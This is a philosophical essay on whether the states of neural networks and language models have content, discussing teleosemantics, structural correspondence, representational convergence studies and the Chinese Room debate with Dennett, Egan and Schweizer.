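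The disjunction problem arises again in the argument from human preferences. Many people believe that a cow has four stomachs, although it has one stomach with four compartments. If the judges share this belief, they will prefer the wrong answer, and training will favour states that produce it. That answer is an error if the states' function is to track facts about cows, but correct if their function is to track what judges believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids this difficulty by assuming that the judges rank answers by truth. Real judges also reward answers for being helpful or harmless, and when they try to reward truth, they can only reward what seems true to them.

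This means that human preferences alone may not settle what a state is about, but the states could still have worldly functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood even though natural selection favours whatever helps an animal to reproduce, and judges who are usually right favour states that track the facts. A stronger case would involve training that rewarded a model according to what happened, such as whether a cow recovered after the treatment the model recommended.

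Another objection is that the functions come from the judges. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state may depend on people for *how* it got its content without depending on them for whether it has any now. A pupil's thoughts about uranium, for example, are still about uranium when the teacher is gone. The comparison is partly fair, but the pupil, unlike a text-only model, has also seen metals, felt heat and handled heavy things. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a representation basic if it does not get its content from other contentful states. Cells in the visual cortex that detect edges are plausible examples of basic representations. A text-only model would have no basic representations of the physical world, and would have to get all its content about that world from people who have them. Teleosemantics does not clearly rule this out, but its standard examples (bees, frogs and edge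 detectors) all involve systems that respond to the world through their own senses.

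## Content fixed by structure

Theories based on causes and functions explain the content of a single state by what it responds to or what it is supposed to guide. Another approach starts with the relations among a system's states. The distances between dots on a map correspond to the distances between towns, even though no dot resembles a town. Perhaps a pattern of activity in a network similarly gets its content from its position among the network's other patterns. If so, a model trained only on text might have states about the world without any senses.

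### Churchland's state spaces

Paul Churchland developed this idea from the 1980s onwards, and it became known as *state-space semantics*. On his view, a concept is a region of activation space, and its content depends on its distance from other regions. One of his examples was a face-recognition network that the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell built. *Radical connectionism* (O'Brien and Opie, 2002) describes this network in some detail.

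The network received pictures as grids of 64 by 64 grey values. A hidden layer of 80 units fed eight output units, which indicated whether the picture showed a face, the person's sex and a code for the person's name. Cottrell trained the network on 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures without faces. The network then identified the same people in 98 per cent of new photographs. With strangers and new scenes, it always distinguished faces from other things and identified the person's sex correctly about 80 per cent of the time. In the hidden layer's activation space, faces occupied one region and everything else another. The face region had a male part and a female part, where each person's photographs formed a cluster. Similar faces produced nearby points.

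On Churchland's view, a point halfway between two people's clusters would represent a face that looks somewhat like both, even if no such face had ever produced it. If a point's content depended only on what had caused it in the past, it would be hard to explain how this point could have any.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that Churchland could not say when two people, or two networks, have concepts with the same content. If a second face network has 40 hidden units, its points have 40 coordinates while the first network's have 80, so no point in one space has the same position as a point in the other. Even if both networks had 80 units, nothing would determine which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other. Churchland could pair two units because both represent the width of the nose, but he would then be assuming that the units have content, which is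 what he set out to explain.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998) answered in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that we should compare the distances between points within each network, not the points' positions. The first table showed a three-unit network's patterns for a cat, a dog and a car. Another network with only two units might produce (0.4, 0.5), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.6) for the same pictures.

| Pair of pictures | Distance in the three-unit network | Distance in the two-unit network |
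|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Cat and car | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Dog and car | 0.94 | 0.51 |

The networks share no units, but the two columns of distances have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. A real comparison would need many more than three pictures. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with differently encoded inputs and different numbers of hidden units to sort colours into categories. The distances in the networks' hidden layers were still similar, and Churchland adopted the measure in his 1998 reply to Fodor and Lepore.

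Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because the units of a computer model do not correspond one to one with the cells or patches of brain they record from. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a similar solution. In another study from the same year, described in *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020), Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared how people and macaque monkeys respond to a varied set of pictures. In both species, the responses in a high-level visual area separated living from non-living things and, within those categories, formed smaller groups such as faces and body parts.

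Comparing distances answers the objection that different networks share no common space, but it does not show what any point is about. To calculate the correlation, we have to know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell pair the points that the same input produced, so their measure relies on what caused each point as well as on structure. It also depends on how we choose to measure similarity. Poldrack points out that there is no single correct space in which to compare patterns of activity, and that comparing one set of similarities with another only moves this indeterminacy down a level.

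### One structure, many matches

O'Brien and Opie distinguish two ways for one thing to resemble another. A paint chip resembles the paint on a wall because it has the same colour. A weather map resembles the weather because it shares a pattern of relations with it. Closely spaced lines on the map correspond to steep changes in air pressure, although the map itself has no such changes. This second kind of resemblance is called *structural correspondence*.

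To define it more exactly, let V be a set of internal states and O a set of things outside the system. Let *f* be a one-to-one mapping from V to O, and let *g* be a one-to-one mapping from relations among the states to relations among the things. Together they form a structural correspondence if the following always holds:

if R(v₁, …, vₙ), then g(R)(f(v₁), …, f(vₙ))

The condition is that whenever some states stand in a relation, the things they match stand in the matching relation. O'Brien and Opie require this only for some of the states and some of their relations. An isomorphism is stricter and leaves nothing in O unmatched.

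Suppose a network has three states, A, B and C, in which a single unit takes the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Three towns lie 10, 20 and 40 kilometres along a straight road. A shop sells a pencil for £1, a pen for £2 and a notebook for £4.

| | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, distance in activation space | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Towns, distance by road | 10 km | 20 km | 30 km |
| Goods, difference in price | £1 | £2 | £3 |

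State B is twice as far from state C as it is from state A. Likewise, the second town is twice as far from the third as it is from the first, and the difference in price between the pen and the third item is twice the difference between the pen and the pencil. Every comparison of distances that holds among the states also holds among the towns and among the prices, so the correspondence cannot make A about the first town rather than the pencil.

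Even a complicated structure can have more than one match if any relation is allowed. The mathematician Max Newman showed this in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world and not what has that structure. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs or longer sequences of things, and we can choose the set however we like. For example, we can stipulate that a certain spoon and the Moon are "1 apart", the Moon and the Eiffel Tower "2 apart", and the spoon and the Eiffel Tower "3 apart". These three things now correspond to A, B and C. So if we say only that some collection of things has a given structure, we say little more than how many things it contains.

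The usual response is to allow only relations that matter for some independent reason, such as distance by road. This rules out the spoon and the Moon but not the prices, because a price difference is as ordinary a relation as a distance.

If structure alone fixed content, representations could also almost never be wrong. When someone draws the middle town in the wrong place, the map still corresponds perfectly to some other possible road. If a map were about whatever it corresponded to, this one would be an accurate map of that other road, not a bad map of the intended one. Robert Cummins dealt with this in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) by separating what a representation depicts from its target, the thing the system is applying it to. Error is then a mismatch between the two, but something other than correspondence has to determine the target.

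### Exploited correspondence

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports broad agreement among defenders of structural theories that a correspondence grounds content only if the system also *exploits* it. This means using the correspondence in a way that explains how the system succeeds at some task. Following Shea, Williams divides exploitation into two conditions.

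The system's processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among its internal states. Suppose brain cells differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to mirror a relation among nearby things. Nothing in the brain responds to the colour of its cells, so these differences would represent nothing. Neuroscientists apply a similar standard. According to Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), calling brain activity a representation implies that later cells use the information it carries in a way that contributes to behaviour, and researchers can test this by changing the activity.

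The other condition is that the system's success must depend on how well its internal relations match the relations outside it. The distances between patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses those distances, the asteroids do not help explain how the frog catches flies.

Place cells, brain cells that fire when a rat is in a particular location, may satisfy both conditions. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. On several models of route planning that Williams cites, the rat's brain activates this network while the rat is not moving and uses the connections to find a short route. On these models, the rat would get lost if the connections did not match the layout of its surroundings.

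The exploitation condition also determines whether A, B and C represent the towns or the prices. Suppose they are states of a delivery robot, which goes next to the town whose state is nearest to the state for its current town. From the second town, it heads for the first. If a landslide adds a 50-kilometre detour between them, the robot still heads for the first town and wastes time. Raising the notebook's price to £9 removes the correspondence with the prices, but the robot works as well as before. Its success depended on the match with the towns, so on this account its states are about the towns.

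DINO is a weaker example of content fixed by structure. Its patterns for cats are closer to its patterns for dogs than to those for cars, which matches how alike these things are. But its training rewarded only matching outputs for altered versions of the same picture. A correspondence with how alike the pictures look would explain its success at that task at least as well as one with how alike the things they show are.

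The chance network, whose random weights happen to match those of the cow network, has all the same structural correspondences. But exploiting a correspondence requires success at a task, and Williams, like Shea, takes a system's tasks from the evolution or learning that established its behaviour. On that view, the chance network has no task, so it exploits none of its correspondences. Structure then helps to explain how a state carries its content, but whether the state has any content still depends partly on history.

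### Thinking with language

O'Brien and Opie rely more heavily on resemblance. They argue for *radical connectionism*, the view that people never think in a sentence-like medium, even when they are talking to themselves. It differs both from the language of thought hypothesis and from a compromise that they call ecumenical connectionism, on which the brain perceives without symbols but uses English or another natural language for abstract thought. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

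1. In a conventional computer, symbols do not resemble what they stand for, and separate rules determine how the machine processes them. A theory of content for symbols therefore has to appeal to causes.
2. A network has no separate rules, because the connection weights that store what it has learned also produce its responses.
3. Training shapes a network's patterns until the relations among them mirror relations in the domain of its task. In NETtalk, for instance, the patterns came to mirror the correspondences between English letters and sounds.
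4. This resemblance explains what the network can do, so it is also the natural basis for what the network's patterns represent.

Abstract thought seems to be a problem for this view, since nothing in the brain looks like justice or a valid argument. O'Brien and Opie answer that structural correspondence requires no shared physical properties, so the things represented need not have any. The relations among brain states could mirror the relations of consistency and implication among statements. If so, the brain could represent logical relations without using sentences.

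O'Brien and Opie think that words are signals rather than representations. Cummins argued that a word has no content of its own and by convention triggers a concept in the listener. Churchland described conversation as a skill of steering other people's brain activity while they steer yours. O'Brien and Opie combine these ideas with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's observation that children learn to speak to others and later turn speech on themselves. On their account, inner speech coordinates the activity of networks in distant parts of the brain, so language helps people think but is not the medium they think in.

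This fits the evidence that people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic and reason about other minds. The claim that words have no content is harder to accept. It follows from Cummins's view that all representation is isomorphism, but anyone who accepts derived intentionality can say that the word "Napoleon" represents Napoleon by convention, without resembling him.

The fourth step of the argument also needs more than resemblance, because NETtalk's patterns probably resemble many things besides English spelling. Training singles out spelling, because it changed the weights until the patterns matched letters and sounds well enough for the network to succeed. This is a case of exploitation, and it makes the argument more convincing, but the content then depends on exploitation as well as resemblance.

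On O'Brien and Opie's view, a language model trained on text has received only signals. Training should make the model's patterns resemble the relations among those signals, but that doesn't settle whether the patterns also resemble anything in the world.

### Colours, places and dates in text-trained models

Early studies suggested that words for similar colours tend to produce similar patterns in language models that have learned only from text. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) examined three such models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. According to Williams, they gave the models prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and compared the distances between the resulting patterns with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional system of colour coordinates. They found a modest but statistically significant match.

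In a similar 2023 study of space and time, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models when a prompt named them. The probes were fairly accurate, and the activations varied in an orderly way along particular directions. For example, an event tended to lie between earlier and later events along one such direction.

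Williams describes two ways such correspondences could exist without the models representing colours or places. They could be coincidences, since correspondences are easy to find. More plausibly, the text has a matching structure. People use "turquoise" and "teal" in similar sentences because the colours are similar. A model whose patterns mirrored only the use of colour words would mirror the colours as a side effect.

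Deciding between these explanations requires evidence of exploitation. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) provided some evidence of causal sensitivity. They found that when a language model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector to the model's activations that changed its leading candidate from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector after a prompt about China favoured "Beijing", and after one about Somalia, "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and it often raised the right city's ranking without making it the answer. Still, it suggests that some relations between patterns, unlike the colours of brain cells, influence behaviour.

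Whether the match with the world explains the model's *success* depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong if its task is to name the capital, but "Warsaw" remains the best answer if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams uses training to decide between these tasks. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thinks training on human preferences can give a model a task that involves more than text, which would favour states that correspond to the world. But he does not think such a task is necessary. A model that only predicts text might still use an accurate map as an intermediate step. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the correct capitals and then predict which mistakes the writer would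 make.

He proposes an experiment to find out. In ordinary text, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so the structure of word use differs slightly from the structure of the facts. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match each structure more closely in turn, and see which change improves the model's performance more. For a model that only predicts text, they would measure improvement by how well it predicts text, not by how many capitals it gets right. For a fair comparison, the structure of word use would have to be something simple, such as how often two names occur together, because no structure could predict text better than the complete statistics of everything people write.

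Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this experiment with two models that had learned only by predicting text. They moved the activations for a city towards or away from the values that matched its real latitude and longitude. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams has reservations because the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models' task was to predict text, and did not compare the map with a rival structure based on word use. The study shows that the models use something that varies with location, but this could be either location itself or the way people write about places.

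### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If very different networks developed the same structure, it would be less likely that the structure merely reflected the statistics of text. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) claimed, in what they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Their explanation is that pictures and text are both products of the same world, so networks that model either well will converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

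To measure this, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision network processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give the formula. For each picture-caption pair *i*, let Nᵃ(i) be the *k* pairs whose pictures are most similar to picture *i* in the vision network, and let Nᵇ(i) be the *k* pairs whose captions are most similar to caption *i* in the language model. The score for pair *i* is the proportion of neighbours that the two lists share:

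sᵢ = |Nᵃ(i) ∩ Nᵇ(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues set *k* to 10. If the ten nearest neighbours of a lighthouse picture and those of its caption have three pairs in common, the score for the lighthouse is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all the pairs. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text scored higher.

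The scores were low. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with DINOv2 and a language model called OpenLlama, they got 0.135, so the two networks shared fewer than one and a half neighbours out of ten on average.

### Similarity by chance

Later work raised doubts about how much of the reported convergence is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. The argument mainly concerns measures that compare all the distances or similarities in two networks at once, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1.

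One reason is that larger networks have more units per layer. The CKA score that two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly with the ratio of units to test items. The other is that larger networks have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the best score is likely to be higher by chance.

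(This is the proof that Landau and Keren describe, but it concerns chance similarity between networks, not correlations with the world.)

To correct for chance, they shuffle the items so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption, and recalculate the best score across layers. They repeat this many times and set a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is the real score minus the threshold, divided by 1 minus the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. A score below the threshold becomes zero.

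Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 picture-caption pairs, as Huh and colleagues had. It reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation between shared-neighbour scores and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as networks become more capable, they become more alike in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they represent them. If so, networks converge on a weaker structure than the one Laakso and Cottrell compared.

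Koepke and colleagues argue that even the agreement between vision and language models about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include almost anything with wheels, because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the vision network can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions that mention the same make of car. They therefore kept the original pictures as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself did not cause the fall. The agreement between vision and language remained stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to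 1 per cent of its items.

They also tested whether the trend had continued, using 55 language models, including recent ones. On benchmarks of arithmetic, science, general knowledge and logic, the stronger new models did not follow the trend line for the original models, and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used, which are closer to predicting text. More detailed captions increased agreement, but the benefit levelled off between 100 and 250 words. The vision and language models still agreed much less with each other at that length than vision models did among themselves.

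These results count against full convergence, but not against a shared coarse structure. Vision and language models do seem to represent cars as more similar to lorries than to cats. If a state's content depends on its exact position among all the others, a vision network and a language model hardly ever represent the same thing, but they often might if only its rough position matters. Structural theories need some way to decide how much similarity is enough for two states to share content, and a similarity score does not provide one.

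### Untrained networks and failed problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with one another as they worked on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. As a baseline, they also tested untrained versions of 14 models with random weights. The untrained models had a higher average CKA score with each other than the trained ones (0.864 compared with 0.612) and a higher proportion of shared neighbours (0.592 compared with 0.435).

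The CKA figures are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang did not correct them for chance. Elsewhere in the paper they also report averages between 0.83 and 0.90 for trained models, without explaining why these differ so much from 0.612. The shared-neighbour result is more informative, because two unrelated networks would share less than 1 per cent of their neighbours in a test of this size. The untrained models had learned nothing about the world, so their agreement must come from the similar design of the networks and from the problems, which were the same for all the models. A high score therefore cannot by itself show that networks have learned the same thing. This does not refute Huh and colleagues, because their main evidence compares networks that receive different kinds of input.

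Usama and Chang also found that trained models were slightly more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most of them got right (0.830). If the models were converging on reality, they should be more alike on the problems they get right. Mathematics was an exception to the overall finding, with scores of 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones.

### What convergence leaves open

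Even complete convergence would not show what networks represent. Two copies of the cow network have a similarity of exactly 1 on every measure, whether state C is about cows, is about grass or has no content. Convergence between independently trained networks is more interesting, because it may mean that they have learned the same regularity in their data. But almost all the cows in those data stood on grass, so the networks could easily converge on grass.

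Huh and colleagues compare the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories gradually reveal how the world is. Landau and Keren argue against the more ambitious reading of the hypothesis on the grounds that similarity scores are a kind of correlation and so cannot solve the disjunction problem. The scores are compatible with the more modest claim that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar and useful structures.

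Landau and Keren think that a better version of the hypothesis would be based on studying networks as they perform particular tasks. Researchers would have to identify the internal states that carry content, find out how later parts of the network use them, and show how they contribute to success and failure. For the structures that vision and language models share, researchers would change the shared structure in each network and check whether both get worse at tasks that depend on the same facts.

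## Whether the content belongs to the network or to its interpreters

Theories based on functions or structure try to explain which content a network's state has. Someone could accept them as a good guide to how people interpret networks and still deny that the states would be about anything if nobody interpreted them. John Searle took this view of every state that a machine has merely by running a program. Other philosophers agree with much of what he says about machines but doubt that brains are any different.

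### Searle's argument

Searle introduced the Chinese Room in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). Ten years later, in *Scientific American*, he set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They process symbols according to shape, not meaning.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself is neither the same thing as content nor enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

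The Chinese Room supports premise 3. A man who reads only English sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which shapes to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of them. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either, since the man has everything relevant that the computer would have.

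Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, defends premise 3 without relying on the man's ignorance. He argues that any formal system has many interpretations, and that its form cannot determine which one is correct. For example, suppose a circuit's output voltage is high when both input voltages are high and low otherwise. Nothing in the circuit determines whether "high" means true or false. The circuit computes "and" if "high" means true, but "or" if "high" means false, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

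In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) claims to refute premise 3 wherever people can specify what counts as a correct output. Choi points out that the rulebook could not just list questions with their answers. Someone could ask for the sum of any two numbers, so a finite book would need general methods such as carrying digits. Even a list covering every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 10^400 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

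This is a good correction to the picture of a man looking up stock phrases. But Searle already grants that the program produces the right answers. Choi moves from right answers to meaning by defining meaning, within a domain, as a selection and ordering of functions that produces correct outputs. Searle has no reason to accept this definition, because the circuit's outputs are correct for both "and" and "or", and somebody has to say which standard applies.

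### Systems, robots and simulated brains

Defenders of the systems reply say that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. On their view, the story does not support premise 3, because it shows only that form is not enough for understanding in the *man*. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. This answer is not decisive, because a system inside the man might have contents that he cannot grasp, just as someone can memorise a coded message without knowing what it means. But the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the system does have such contents.

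In the robot reply, the computer controls a robot whose cameras and limbs connect the computer's symbols to things in the world. This reply doesn't dispute premise 3, but it denies that the robot has only a program. Searle took this as a concession that a program alone is not enough. He also put the man inside the robot, where, without knowing it, he receives some characters from a camera and sends out others that move an arm. His ignorance matters less here, because on causal theories a state gets its content from its connections with the world. No part of the system has to know about those connections, just as no cell in the visual cortex knows what makes it fire.

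The brain-simulator reply attacks premise 3. It imagines a program that reproduces every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If that program had no contents, it would be hard to see why the speaker has any. Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in a huge arrangement of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and claimed that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that a simulation copies the form of the firings but not the brain's power to produce contents, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. But a simulated calculation of 7 + 5 does produce 12. The dispute is over whether content is more like wetness or more like a sum.

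Schweizer suggests that Searle's argument may depend largely on consciousness. Searle holds that mental content depends on conscious experience, and that symbol manipulation is not enough for consciousness. The man in the Chinese Room consciously grasps English sentences but has no such experience of Chinese ones. On this reading, the Chinese Room shows little about content in systems that nobody claims are conscious, unless content requires consciousness, as Searle believes.

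### The Chinese Gym and the luminous room

Some people thought neural networks escaped Searle's Chinese room argument because they have no rulebook of symbols. In a 1990 article, Searle replied with the Chinese Gym, a hall full of people who speak only English. Each person does the work of one unit in the network, passing signals to the others as instructed. Together they answer questions in Chinese, but Searle claimed that neither any one person nor the gym as a whole understands the answers. He added that an ordinary computer can run any such network one step at a time, so the man in the Chinese room could run it too.

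The same applies to a modern language model. A standard model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications and a billion additions to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A person doing one operation per second would take about 63 years to produce the first token, and might have no idea what it meant.

Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue of *Scientific American*. They doubted that traditional programs could think, but thought that machines organised more like a brain might. They calculated that a gym on the scale of a brain would need the populations of more than 10,000 Earths, and argued that nobody has reliable intuitions about what such a gym could do.

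The Churchlands' main reply was an analogy with light, which they used to argue that premise 3 may be false even if it seems obvious. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagined a critic who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electromagnetic forces cannot be enough for light. The critic is wrong, because the magnet produces waves of the same kind as light, but they are far too long and weak to see. If the critic waves the magnet three times per second, each wave is about 100,000 kilometres long, whereas a wave of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long.

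Searle answered that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical powers and formal symbols have none. That is true of a program written on paper, but a running program is a physical process in which each state causes the next. David Chalmers made this point by parodying Searle's argument: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe cannot produce a crumbly cake.

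The Churchlands' example shows that looking into the room and finding no understanding is poor evidence for premise 3, but not that the right program would be enough for content. Schweizer's argument from multiple interpretations doesn't depend on that kind of evidence, so it still needs an answer. The robot reply suggests that causes and history could provide one by narrowing down the interpretations. Daniel Dennett accepts that they narrow them somewhat, but thinks they never leave exactly one, even in people.

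### Dennett's coin machine

Dennett attacks premise 2, at least as Searle understands it. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) he starts from the drinks machine whose owners move it to Panama. Searle could agree that what the machine's state is about depends on the job its owners give it. Dennett then describes a person who is secretly moved to a planet where a different species looks exactly like horses. The first time she sees one and thinks "horse", she seems to be making a mistake. After many years among these animals, her thought seems to be about them. According to Dennett, no deeper fact in her head settles when the change happened, and none in the machine does either.

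Dennett also imagines someone who wants to survive in hibernation until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and plan ahead. Searle would call its intentionality derived, since its goals come from the sleeper's. But natural selection shaped human bodies and brains in ways that helped genes survive. Dennett argues that if intentionality is derived when a design serves something else, then human intentionality is derived too.

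Natural selection, however, does not interpret anything. If a frog's state is about food because of selection, the state has original intentionality as defined here. Dennett's argument is therefore weaker against teleosemantics than against Searle. It challenges the idea that some further fact makes one interpretation uniquely correct when function and behaviour leave several open.

Dennett's own account of belief starts from how people predict behaviour. Someone can predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, from its design, or by treating it as a player that wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett calls this last method the *intentional stance*. In his view, a system has beliefs if people can use the intentional stance to predict its behaviour reliably and find a pattern that the other methods would miss. A lectern does not meet this condition, because saying that it believes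 it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there adds nothing to what people can already predict from its weight.

A common objection is that using the intentional stance itself requires beliefs. If the chess computer's states have content only because Ann interprets them, her interpretation must have content too. If the content of her interpretation depends on Ben interpreting her, the regress continues, and it doesn't help if Ann and Ben interpret each other. Dennett can reply that no actual interpreter is necessary, because the pattern in the computer's behaviour exists whether or not anybody uses it. This stops the regress, but it makes him more of a realist than his talk of stances suggests. Content then depends on patterns in a system's behaviour, and it is indeterminate only where different interpretations fit those patterns equally well.

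### Egan's intentional gloss

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, starts from how scientists explain a capacity such as vision. One of her examples is the filter in David Marr's theory that finds zero-crossings. It smooths the light intensities in an image and then looks for places where the rate of change peaks. Suppose a row of smoothed intensities is 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50. The differences between neighbours are 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, and the differences between those are 10, 10, −10, −10. The zero-crossing is where this last list changes sign, between the intensities 20 and 40, in the middle of the transition from dark to light.

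Egan holds that the mathematical function is essential to the explanation. A visual filter would compute the same function if it processed sounds or belonged to a brain in a vat. She calls the statement that its output represents edges an *intentional gloss*. The gloss shows how the mathematics helps to explain what readers wanted to understand, namely how an animal sees its surroundings.

Egan illustrates this with Visua, an imaginary visual device whose states vary with the edges of objects on Earth. Light behaves differently on Twin Earth, so the states of a physically identical device there vary with shadows, which helps creatures there to see where things are. A textbook for both planets would have to say that the device represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. In Egan's story, the book sells badly because readers on Earth want to know how they detect edges.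 The choice of content depends on the readers, although the mathematics is the same for both planets.

Misrepresentation also belongs to the gloss. If Visua responds to a shadow on Earth in dim light, it has computed its usual function correctly and failed only at the task of finding edges. When the cow network outputs "cow" in response to a camel on grass, its arithmetic is correct, and the output is wrong only relative to the task of detecting cows.

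A network that learned modular addition fits Egan's account well. Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the network places numbers on a circle and adds them there. This explains how it succeeds. A version for the number twelve could add hours or semitones, since a musical scale repeats after twelve semitones. The circle would work equally well for either. For most large networks, nobody has found such a familiar function. Engineers can write down exactly what the weights compute, but a formula with a billion numbers doesn't provide the understanding Egan wants from mathematics.

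Realists about content think that states have contents independently of anyone's explanatory purposes. They can object that Egan keeps the facts that determine content and only stops calling them that. Her theory proper includes facts about the normal environment, such as that sharp changes in intensity at several scales usually mark a real boundary. She also says that a structure can represent something only if the device uses it in a way that helps with the task. Other theories use such facts to determine content. Egan replies that these facts do not fully determine it. She writes that it is "something of a fool's errand" to decide whether the frog's state is about flies, food or small dark moving things.

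Egan's mathematical content is open to the same doubt, since the circuit computes "and" on one reading and "or" on the other. She partly accepts this. She says that even mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale, because it connects a mechanism with functions that scientists already understand. She doesn't claim to have explained the scientists' own intentionality.

### Schweizer and projected content

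Schweizer goes further and denies that anything in nature has original intentionality. He begins with an argument he finds in the philosopher Franz Brentano. Minds have intentional content, natural science cannot explain intentional content, and so natural science cannot explain minds. Most defenders of naturalistic theories reject the claim about what science can explain. Schweizer accepts it and, under the slogan "representation without intentionality", rejects the claim that minds have intentional content, at least in the traditional sense. In his view, brains may contain maps and other internal models, but people project content onto these because it is convenient.

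He argues that the same inner state can have many different causes. If someone swaps a cup for an exact duplicate while its owner is out of the room, her perceptual state is the same when she returns, so nothing in the state determines which cup it is about. He thinks more detailed causal or evolutionary theories can establish useful correlations but not genuine aboutness, which would require something like an arrow from the mind to the object. Teleosemanticists can reasonably answer that they never claimed to provide such a connection. If a state's history explains why it is correct in one case and incorrect in another, it has content as defined here.

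According to the robot reply, a robot that could do everything a human does would have original intentionality, because humans have it. Schweizer also reverses this argument. He argues that engineers could explain all the robot's behaviour without finding any such property, so we should conclude that humans lack it too. A teleosemanticist would object that the engineers had found intentionality when they explained what each part was for and when it had failed.

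Schweizer distinguishes his view from Dennett's because it concerns internal details as well as behaviour. He says that even a complete description of the brain's workings would not reveal that any of its states is about anything. On his view, people project content onto those states. But to project "giraffe" onto a brain state, they must be able to mean giraffes. He holds that words get their reference from a community and its surroundings, not from inner states, but he admits that this account of public language still relies on mental and intentional notions. So the regress that threatened the intentional stance is a more serious problem for him, because he has no patterns of real content to stop it.

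### What an experiment could show

The two identical networks trained on different teams' labels, one for cows and one for grass, show how hard these views are to test. Both answer yes to a camel on grass. A realist who counts the labelling as part of a network's history says only the cow network is wrong. On Egan's account, whether either network is wrong depends on the task its users have in mind, and on Schweizer's there is no further fact to find. Measuring the networks could not favour any of these views, because all their activations and outputs are the same.

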